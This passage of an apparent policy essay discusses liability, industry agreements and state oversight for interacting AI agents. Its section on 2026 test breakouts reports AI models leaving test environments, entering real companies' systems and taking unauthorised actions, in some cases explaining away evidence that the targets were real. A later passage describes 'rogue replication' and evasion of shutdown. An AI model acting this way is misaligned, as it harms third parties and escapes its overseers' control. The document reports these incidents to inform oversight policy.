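| Joint and several: the bakery collects from the pool, which recovers only the marketplace's own share | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several: the solvent firms split the supplier's share in proportion to their own | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
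| Each firm owes its own share and has insurance | $100,000 | $30,000, through its insurer | $20,000, through its insurer |

If each firm pays only its own share, the bakery bears the loss from the supplier's insolvency, even though it did nothing wrong. Under joint and several liability, the pool might have to pay $70,000 even though it bears only a fifth of the blame. Some laws compromise, such as an Oregon statute that makes each defendant liable only for its own share but lets a court reallocate a share that can't be collected, with exemptions for some defendants.

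The exact percentages can also matter because, in many US states, a claimant who is more than half to blame gets nothing. If the bakery had ignored a gas alarm and a jury put its share of the blame at 50%, it could recover $50,000, but at 51% it would recover nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses mock jurors to study how people respond to such "liability cliffs" and how they reassign fault from AI systems. An AI agent can't pay, so any blame that jurors want to put on it has to go to someone else or reduce the victim's compensation.

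### Compulsory insurance

Insurance gives the bakery its full $100,000 without making the pool or the marketplace pay on the supplier's behalf. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that trade over a blockchain, would require every agent to carry liability insurance. The insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was liable. In the bakery's case, the insurer would have the slow job of sorting through three firms' records. The proposal also considers having agents post their own cryptocurrency as collateral.

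The paper recommends relying at first on the people who create or operate the agents, then shifting gradually to insurance and collateral. It objects that fully liable owners will control their agents tightly and limit what they can do. For the bakery, tighter control would be an advantage. Even with insurance, owners should probably keep part of the risk, for example by paying the first $10,000 of each claim.

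Insurers can cover independent accidents cheaply. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, annual claims will come to about $10 million, or $1,000 per firm. But if the firms' agents all run on one model and a bad update makes them fail together, claims could reach $1 billion in a week. This shared dependence on one model makes insurance much harder to provide. If insurers raised premiums as their exposure to a single model grew, firms would have a reason to use different ones.

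### Agents of different owners under current law

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how information has to pass along this chain, since the model's provider understands the model best and the deployer understands how it is used. If someone changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, they take on the provider's duties, and the original provider must usually cooperate with them. An agent that buys chlorine probably isn't high-risk, and the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

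These roles describe how one agent gets from its developer to its user. The pool, the marketplace and the supplier are each at the end of a separate chain, and the damage came from their interaction. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act falls short here because managing such risks requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single participant can get. They suggest starting by combining the information that authorities already collect. The Act also gives individuals no right to sue under it, so the bakery would have to rely on other laws.

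The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024) is one such law. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. Courts must consider how a product can be expected to interact with other products, and if several producers are liable, each is liable for the full amount. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property that they use solely for work, so the bakery's ovens wouldn't qualify. If the gas had ruined furniture in the flat upstairs, the tenant might have a claim. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the EU has dropped a separate AI Liability Directive.

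In the United States, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Applying the employer's rule to AI agents therefore requires an analogy, which doesn't help much in the chlorine case because no agent did anything a court would blame an employee for. Product liability is another possible route. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed some product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed.

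In another case, a federal judge provisionally ordered the AI company Perplexity in March 2026 to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not. Perplexity appealed. The dispute is about access rather than shared damage, but it shows that an agent can do what its user authorized and still lack permission from the other party.

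### Is ordinary law enough?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a statement by legal experts, argues that the people and companies involved must be liable for harm caused by AI, because AI systems aren't legal persons. According to the summary in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), contracts will usually settle who pays within a supply chain, and negligence covers most other cases. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses they couldn't foresee.

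English law also addresses the problem of the ten pools. As Mishcon de Reya explains, if several parties each break a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, a court may need to find only that each made a material contribution, even if no single contribution was necessary. The taskforce saw no reason in principle why this couldn't apply to AI. A firm that pays can then seek a contribution towards the damages from the others under a 1978 Act. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* discusses this in relation to a hospital trust and an AI developer. Some duties are stricter. An employer can't delegate its duty to provide a safe system of work, so if the gas had injured one of the pool's own workers, the pool would probably be liable even if it had used the agent carefully.

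Courts have long adapted these rules to new machines, and they can look at the facts of each accident. A new statute's definition of "agent" or "deployer" might be out of date within a year. But the taskforce's statement isn't binding, and Pinsent Masons notes that courts have examined few cases of liability for AI harm.

Critics point to harms that don't fit the existing rules. The material contribution rule helps only if each party broke a duty, but Reid and colleagues note that some harms come from many reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to sue. The bakery would then bear the loss, because under the statement, as quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform like Moltbook, and nobody can trace the harm to any one principal's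 choices. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the taskforce left open how contracts between the owners of several agents would interact with their liability to third parties.

The bakery would also find it hard to prove its case, because it would need records from three firms, each with a reason to interpret them in its own favour. In *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes. Courts can order firms to hand over documents, but only if the firms kept them, and a small bakery might give up before it got that far.

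Ordinary law could probably deal with the chlorine accident. A good lawyer would find at least one careless rule, and the more often agents get stuck in loops like this one, the harder it will be for a firm to call the next one unforeseeable. The first victims of a new kind of interaction failure are in a worse position, because firms can defend themselves by calling the failure unforeseeable until it becomes well known. Strict liability with compulsory insurance, limited to agents that can cause physical damage or move large sums, would protect those victims without making any AI system a legal person.

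It would help much less when many people each lose a little. Suppose the three agents had instead raised the price of chlorine, so that the same $100,000 loss fell on 100,000 customers at $1 each. No customer would hire a lawyer over a dollar, and most would never know they had lost it. If the agents had only reacted to one another's public prices, there might be no unlawful agreement to prove. A group lawsuit could help if the firms had broken a rule, but a regulator that monitors prices across the market would be more likely to notice the loss and could change the rules that allowed it.

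## What do AI developers need to agree on?

If ten developers each supplied a tenth of the agents in a marketplace, and each developer's agents caused ten serious faults a year, a developer that halved its own faults would reduce the total only from 100 to 95. Its agents would still read files, prices and messages from the other nine developers' agents, which it couldn't inspect or correct. It would also pay the full cost of the extra care, and might not be able to charge for it.

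### How safe agents leave the market

Suppose a safe agent costs its seller $1.20 per job to run and is worth $1.40 to a buyer. A risky agent costs $0.70 and is worth $0.90. Either sale leaves 20 cents for the buyer and seller to share, so if buyers could tell the agents apart, both kinds would sell.

If buyers can't tell them apart, and half of the agents are safe, a buyer will pay at most the average value:

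½ × 1.40 + ½ × 0.90 = 1.15

The safe seller would lose 5 cents on every job, so it leaves. Buyers then realise that only risky agents remain and pay at most $0.90, so a risky seller still makes up to 20 cents per job. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his main example. The problem doesn't occur in every market. If at least 60% of the agents had been safe, buyers would have paid $1.20 or more and the safe seller could have stayed.

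A certificate that buyers trust lets the safe seller charge up to $1.40 again. Suppose certification costs 10 cents per job, whether or not the agent passes. A risky seller that gets a certificate can charge up to 50 cents more, so it gains by applying if its chance of passing is better than one in five. If the auditor passes half of the risky agents and every seller applies, only two thirds of the certified agents are safe. Buyers will then pay only about $1.23, but the safe seller now needs $1.30, so it leaves again.

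A certificate can be unreliable even if the auditor is accurate, because an agent might pass in March and switch to a new model in April. Jenkins and colleagues list open research questions, including when one test is enough, who watches for later changes, who can suspend an approval and what evidence justifies renewing it. Sellers may also choose and pay their own auditors. Bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies in the same way, and those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis. An auditor who tests each agent alone will also miss failures that arise when agents interact.

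Even a perfect certificate does not prevent harm to third parties. If 15 cents of the safe agent's value comes from sparing other people harm, the agent is worth only $1.25 to the buyer. When agents are sold at cost, the buyer gains 5 cents from a safe one and 20 cents from a risky one, so the buyer will knowingly choose the risky one. To prevent this, developers would have to agree on a minimum standard, or the law would have to make someone pay for the harm.

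### Five kinds of agreement

The table shows where the main candidates stood in late 2026.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What binds them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication protocols | Most large AI and cloud companies | Agents that ignore the format can't connect | Any assurance about how a connected agent behaves |
| Identity standards | The US standards agency and the hundreds who sent it comments | Nothing yet | A finished standard |
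| Incident sharing | Several developers, a test contractor and a UK government institute, each on its own terms | Mostly reputation, plus some reporting laws | A common threshold, a deadline and an independent investigator |
| Testing of one another's models | Developers, contractors and government institutes | Contracts, and the developer's power to withhold a model | One set of rules for everyone who runs tests |
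| Joint tests of agents from different companies | Researchers, on a small scale | Nothing | A host, funding and agreed scenarios |

These agreements are strongest when a developer would hurt itself by breaking them. For example, a developer that ignores a protocol cuts its agents off from other companies' tools. Agreements to report incidents are weaker, because a developer that hides an incident mostly harms other people.

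### Protocols and identity

Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. It began as an internal project at Anthropic, which made it public in November 2024. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic handed MCP to it. The new foundation lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP. RCPmag's *Linux Foundation Unites Major Tech Firms to Launch Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among its top-tier members. Another 97 organisations joined in February 2026, including JPMorgan Chase and the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that government organisations were among those that joined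 in May 2026.

Google gave Agent2Agent (A2A), its format for messages between agents, to the Linux Foundation as a separate project, and Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also joined the project (InfoQ, 2025). The same article quoted a sceptic who thought MCP had not yet proved mature and stable.

These protocols make it easier for agents to connect, but not necessarily safer. In terms of May's criterion, they add links without adding self-regulation. They could still help spread a safety rule. For example, if the standard format required every handover to name the agent's owner, developers would have to comply to stay connected. But the rule would have to be easy to follow, because anyone can modify an open protocol and companies could switch to a version without the rule.

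Identity standards are at a much earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST published it on 5 February and took comments until April. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a wider programme that NIST launched later in February, through which it also sought advice on agent security. The identity draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a 10 November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. Even a finished NIST standard would normally be voluntary for private companies,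 but it would gain force if banks and marketplaces refused to deal with agents that didn't meet it.

### The test breakouts of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose tests were involved, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

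Irregular also ran tests for Anthropic's rivals. Meta said in early August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during an Irregular test (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*; ABC News, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google confirmed on 18 September, after a *Wall Street Journal* report, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The public therefore learned of Google's incidents about seven weeks after that notice and four months after they happened.

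Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents disclosed after Anthropic's to the same underlying problem. A made-up company in one test scenario shared its name with a real website, and the test machines had internet access by mistake. One supplier's error thus led models from several competing developers to treat the real site as part of the exercise.

OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that sharing information about incidents is useful, because it led Anthropic to look for similar problems and find one with a different cause. Anthropic then told the contractor, Irregular, which told other developers. Each step depended on someone choosing to pass the news on. A developer that didn't use Irregular would have had to learn about the problem from the press.

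Pooling records would also help because these events are rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a developer that runs 5,000 tests has a 39% chance of having at least one case in its records. If four such developers pool their records, the chance rises to 86%.

But developers can share only the incidents they notice. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. To turn the January case into a warning, a reporting rule would also have had to require developers to search their test records regularly.

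Companies may also interpret their own incidents too kindly. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. After studying them further, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google doesn't consider its own cases misalignment. Google may be right, since it says Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. But Anthropic's change of mind is a good reason to want an outside investigator. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate for at least eight weeks. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

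### Who has to report, and to whom

The law required less than this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents had entered.

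At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He argued that the lessons of serious incidents shouldn't stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

US aviation offers a possible model. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and get limited protection from penalties in return. That makes reporting less risky, which matters for AI because the first company to disclose a new kind of incident could get the worst publicity, while a company that waits can present its own case as one of several. A short deadline for everyone would remove the advantage of waiting. The first report could be brief; in this case, "check any test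 you bought from Irregular" would have been enough to start the search.

### Testing one another's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each could look for faults that the other's tests had missed, but neither committed to doing it again. Both also had a commercial interest in the results, so readers had reason to want a neutral tester as well.

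Tests run by contractors and government institutes need rules too. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident of its own. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

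Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These include cutting off the internet by default, stating which systems are off limits, checking that the task is solvable, and running a live monitor that can end the test. Anthropic can enforce the list by withholding a model, but can't impose it on tests of other companies' models. A contractor with four customers may therefore face four different lists, and a mismatch between them could cause another accident.

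OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made broader commitments at the White House on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call the commitments voluntary. A company that failed an audit might hurt its reputation or lose customers, but nobody could sue it on the basis of a "morally binding" commitment.

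### Testing different companies' agents together

None of these arrangements requires developers to test their agents alongside other developers' agents, although customers will use them together. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. The AI Village runs agents from several companies together, but it isn't a safety test that an agent has to pass.

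Testing every combination of models would be impractical. If six developers each have three models, those 18 models make 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, before anyone varies the instructions or tools. A host would have to choose a few realistic settings, such as a marketplace with a shared job queue, and plant some faults to see whether they spread.

Researchers can already do much of this without an agreement, because they can buy access to released models. They need the developers' cooperation to test models before release and to see the reasoning behind a model's actions. Developers might accept an arrangement in which each receives its own agents' full records, but only the messages those agents received from other companies' agents. The host would see everything and publish how the agents performed as a group.

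### What stands in the way

Trade secrets are probably the easiest obstacle to manage. The record of a test run can reveal how a model works, how the test works and where the victim's defences are weak. Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted record and hold back the others to protect the organisations affected. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share such evidence. An independent investigator could read the full record and send other developers only the cause, the date and the fix.

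Competition law is harder, because some useful agreements look like cartels. If the sellers in the earlier example all agreed to withdraw their risky agents, the lowest cost of supplying an agent would rise from $0.70 to $1.20. A competition authority would see rivals jointly removing a cheap product. Sharing facts about an accident is much less likely to cause trouble than agreeing on what to sell or when to release it, and lawmakers can protect it explicitly. A US law of 2015, for example, shielded companies that shared information about cyber threats from antitrust claims. Anthropic says that coordinating the pace of development across the field requires government as well as industry. (Limits on what models can do are mainly a question for states.)

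Standards can also protect the companies that write them from smaller competitors. If an audit costs $1 million a year, a safe seller with a margin of 20 cents per job needs 5 million jobs to pay for it. A company with 500 million jobs would pay only 0.2 cents per job. If the two sellers split the cost of both audits in proportion to their volume, each would pay about 0.4 cents per job. But the large company is unlikely to propose this, because it would pay for almost all of its small rival's audit.

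OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to build their own standards body. OpenAI said in September that the three had been working together on safety for weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They know the most about the newest models, so their involvement is valuable. But smaller developers, customers and outside researchers should have votes too, especially on fees and on what counts as a pass.

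All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, so it doesn't cover developers in China or Europe. Its biggest gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even if the maker of an open-weight model joined later, it couldn't recall the copies already in use or see how users had changed them.

Marketplaces, banks and payment networks could partly close this gap by requiring a certificate from whoever runs an agent, whichever model it uses. A business that built a careful agent on an open-weight model could then qualify, while one that removed the model's safety training would find it harder to sell anything. But this works only where agents need a service that can refuse them, so it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer.

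## What does the population view change for states?

Banks and marketplaces can refuse to deal with an unsafe agent, but only a state can fine its owner, inspect a data centre or sign a treaty. Most rules states have written for the most advanced AI apply to individual models. A state that takes the population view also has to consider what happens when a model's surroundings change while the model stays the same.

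### Rules that attach to a model

Suppose a developer tests a model in March and finds it safe to release. In June a customer gives it a code browser and a debugger. In September the customer runs 5,000 copies, and in December connects them to other companies' agents. The copies may then have very different capabilities from those the developer tested, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

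Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call capability improvements that don't come from changing the model itself non-model gains. An inference gain comes from using more computing power while a model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using roughly twice as many tokens. A systems gain comes from tools, surrounding software or teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. An asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues also expect that as AI systems spread and affect one another, they will produce "diffusion effects" that nobody can predict from tests of the model.

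The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation used to run the model doesn't count, and including it would make little difference. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet used about 130 billion tokens. If each token took a trillion operations, the whole run took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or about 1.3% of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider its tools and number of users when it does, but the designation still applies to a model rather than to a population of running systems.

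EU rules partly cover interaction between AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for developers to test them with tools attached, and lists collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems among the sources of risk. The code also mentions safeguards for groups of agents, such as identifiers and communication protocols, but each developer decides whether they are suitable. Managing the risks of interaction is therefore left to the company that made the model, which usually can't see the other agents. Companies that supply the tools agents use mostly fall outside the AI Act's categories.

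Gardhouse and colleagues point out that laws in California and New York start from the developer rather than the model, which avoids some arguments about how to classify an agent. However, California's law covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover a firm that rents someone else's model and runs a million agents on it. The law's heaviest duties fall on covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

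AI companies' own safety frameworks also focus on testing before release. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly ask what someone with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do. This is more useful than asking what the model can do by itself, because it accounts for tools a customer might add, such as a debugger, but it leaves out how thousands of customers' agents might accidentally affect one another.

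Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators shifted attention from its models to its customers. But the authors want to add to model rules, not replace them, and they accept that the underlying model still limits what tools and running time can achieve. This seems right, since a developer that trains a fault out of a model removes it from every copy. Their case is stronger for tools and running time, where they cite measured gains, than for interaction, where they mostly list possible risks.

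### Would the slowdown proposals slow a fleet?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Several more detailed proposals followed in November. A simple way to test them against the population view is to ask whether they would affect a company that runs more and more copies of the same model.

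This is a realistic case. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, 2026). At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 agents would grow to 46,000 in a year, and the number of possible pairs would rise from 50 million to about 1.06 billion. Actual fleets may grow more slowly, both because Epoch expects capacity growth to slow and because owners can use extra capacity to let each agent think for longer. By May's criterion, adding agents is destabilising only if each agent also gains links, but a rule that doesn't account for growth on this scale leaves out a lot.

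*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei suggests the law set this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

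While the developer waits, it can keep running its older model on as many machines as it can get. At last year's rate of growth, the capacity to run that model would rise by about 6% in 14 days and 46% in 90. When the wait ends, the developer can add any number of copies of the new model. The waiting period would therefore slow the move from one model to the next, as Amodei wants, but it wouldn't limit how many copies of an existing model the developer runs. The inside evaluators might do more, because with access similar to an employee's they could see how many copies were running and what the copies had started to do, provided the law let them examine operations as well as new models.

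OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. That criticism is fair if developers judge their own safeguards, but it would be less fair if auditors, governments or international bodies enforced mandatory standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for such enforcement in September, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

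Pachocki has also suggested a common yardstick called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gives a probability of pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each point, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of ¼ would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

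Every copy of a model gives the same probabilities, so 46,000 copies have the same perplexity as one. Giving the copies tools or letting them exchange messages doesn't change their perplexity. A company could therefore comply with a limit on perplexity and still run many times more copies each year.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised different objections on 4 December, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This training might make a model far better at finding security flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

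Kaplan's last objection has a counterpart for fleets. A capability limit could make fleets grow faster, because a company that can't use a better model may run more copies of the permitted one. Extra copies are often a poor substitute, though. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams did much worse than a single agent when each step depended on the one before. A capability limit could still do a lot of good, but a state that adopted one would have more reason to monitor fleet sizes.

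| Proposal | What it limits | Effect on a growing fleet of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | How soon a new model can help build the next | Delays the new model's copies in that work, but not the old model's |
| Capability limit based on perplexity | How well one model predicts text | None |
| Evaluators inside companies | Nothing directly | They could report the growth if they have access to operations |

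A state could cover this gap by also requiring developers to repeat their risk assessment whenever the capacity they use to run a model doubles, or when its agents gain a new kind of access, such as to payments. At a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, so this would mean roughly two extra assessments a year. Developers could test larger groups of copies each time instead of repeating their tests of a single copy.

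### What a state can verify

A state that wants to influence the whole population has several levers, and each depends on facts that it can check only in part.

| Lever | What a state can verify | What it can't easily verify |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Chip sales, buildings and electricity use | How many agents the chips run, and for what purpose |
| Cloud providers | Who rents capacity, and how much | What customers do on hardware they rent and run privately |
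| Payment systems | Which accounts paid for what | Payments that bypass banks |
| Identity systems | Whether a credential belongs to a registered person or company | Whether the owner still controls the agent |
| Cross-border incident notice | Whether a notice matches domestic companies' logs | Whether another state's silence means that nothing happened |

Computing capacity is the easiest to see, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but it is a poor guide to the number of agents. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts can power about 67,000 chips if each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.5 kilowatts. Those chips could run about 670,000 agents if each chip serves ten, but only about 8,300 if each agent needs eight chips. Inspectors could narrow the range with the operator's records, but they would then have to check those records as well as count chips. A limit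 on total capacity would also restrict harmless agents as much as dangerous ones.

Cloud providers know more about how their customers use computing power. Goemans and colleagues consider using that knowledge to check customers' identities, scan some of their activity automatically, and look for unusual patterns in the computing power they use. But critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Scanning on a large scale may be illegal or too expensive, and misuse may take too little computing power to show up as an unusual pattern.

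The signals would be more useful together. Suppose a provider has a million customers, the scanner wrongly flags one in 1,000, and the pattern monitor wrongly flags one in 100. Alone, the scanner would raise 1,000 false alarms and the monitor 10,000. If their errors are independent, only about ten innocent customers would set off both. But the errors may not be independent. A security firm that tests software for flaws, for example, could easily set off both alarms, though a provider that had verified the firm's identity could take its business into account.

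States are well placed to help identify agents, because they already register people and companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be the best way to set up credentials for agents on the open internet. They also suggest allowing each person only one root credential, from which all that person's agents would derive theirs. A buyer's agent could then see that 20 favourable reviews all came from the seller's own agents, and ignore them. A state can't make agents on foreign servers carry a credential, but it can let domestic banks and marketplaces turn away agents without one.

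Payment systems could give a state some influence even over an agent with no credential. Reid and colleagues describe "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown. If the agent has to rent computing power, blocking its payments could slow it down. This wouldn't stop an agent that broke into other people's computers, or one that paid in cryptocurrency without using an exchange.

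Incident reporting matters more when agents interact across borders. If the pool, the marketplace and the supplier in the chlorine accident had been in three countries, each country's regulator would have had about a third of the record. EU rules require companies to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their own system. Gardhouse and colleagues think this link will often be difficult to establish for agents, and all three firms could honestly conclude that they had none. A rule that required any company whose agent was involved to report the incident would work better. Liability law could settle later who has to pay.

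### What international bodies have done

International bodies have recognised that interacting agents pose risks, but have done little to monitor them. More than 30 countries back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. Reid and colleagues report that this second edition covers agents much more than the first did. The report found that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add further risks. A shared assessment can help governments agree on what to regulate, but it doesn't oblige them to act.

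The international network of government AI institutes ran its third joint testing exercise in 2025. The exercise examined whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or posed cybersecurity risks. It tested agents in several languages, mainly one at a time. The institutes could work together in the same way to test a mixed group of agents from different developers, a test that no single company has much reason to organise.

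Singapore's framework for agents and the Five Eyes security agencies' guidance, both from 2026, advise organisations on how to deploy agents safely. Following this advice may help an organisation run its own agents better, but neither document creates a body that could monitor agents across companies or halt them. The UK's AI Security Institute has gone a little further in examining population effects. Goemans and colleagues describe its societal resilience programme, which includes research on whether autonomous agents could make the financial system less stable.

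Staffing limits how much more states can do. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, in six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. METR had about 30 people working almost entirely on risks from agents. The AI Office paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offered research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. A law requiring the AI Office to monitor the whole population of agents in Europe would achieve little without many more staff and much better pay.

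### One authority or many

A central authority could in principle fill several of the gaps that Reid and colleagues identify. It could cancel an agent's credential everywhere at once, order marketplaces in different countries to halt together, and look for dangerous clusters across all of them. But its mistakes would also take effect everywhere, and anyone who captured it would gain control over a large part of the economy.

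The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several overlapping bodies make rules and no single authority controls the whole. The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying it. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities. They found that small and medium-sized departments were generally better than large ones at patrolling and responding to calls, though reformers at the time wanted to merge small departments into large ones. Services such as crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale, and several departments could share a laboratory.

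A similar division could suit AI agents. Marketplaces and national regulators would supervise the agents they deal with directly, since they know what normal business looks like. They would share a few services that work badly on a small scale, such as a register of cancelled credentials and a team of incident investigators.

Ostrom's later work shows why this might fail. Many of the communities that managed fisheries and pastures well without a central authority had clear membership, and their members could see what the others were taking. Agents on the open internet often have neither advantage, because owners can create new identities and nobody can see most of what the agents do. Agents would therefore need credentials and logs before anyone could expect their owners to govern themselves this way.

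Overlapping rules also let companies choose which rules they face. Paz warned about companies avoiding thresholds, which they can do partly by spreading functions across countries. Agents make this easy, because a company can split one job among five agents in different countries, and no single agent looks important by itself. Regulators would have to compare records to see that the five were working together.

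*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen, 2025) recommends early intervention, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a response in time. A polycentric system, with several regulators, should be good at adapting because they can try different rules and copy whichever works, but it will probably be worse at responding quickly. If a harmful instruction doubles its reach every ten seconds, a dozen regulators won't have time to confer. They would need to agree beforehand on who can slow which agents and for how long, and give some legal protection to whoever acts in good faith.

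### Do many systems make treaties harder?

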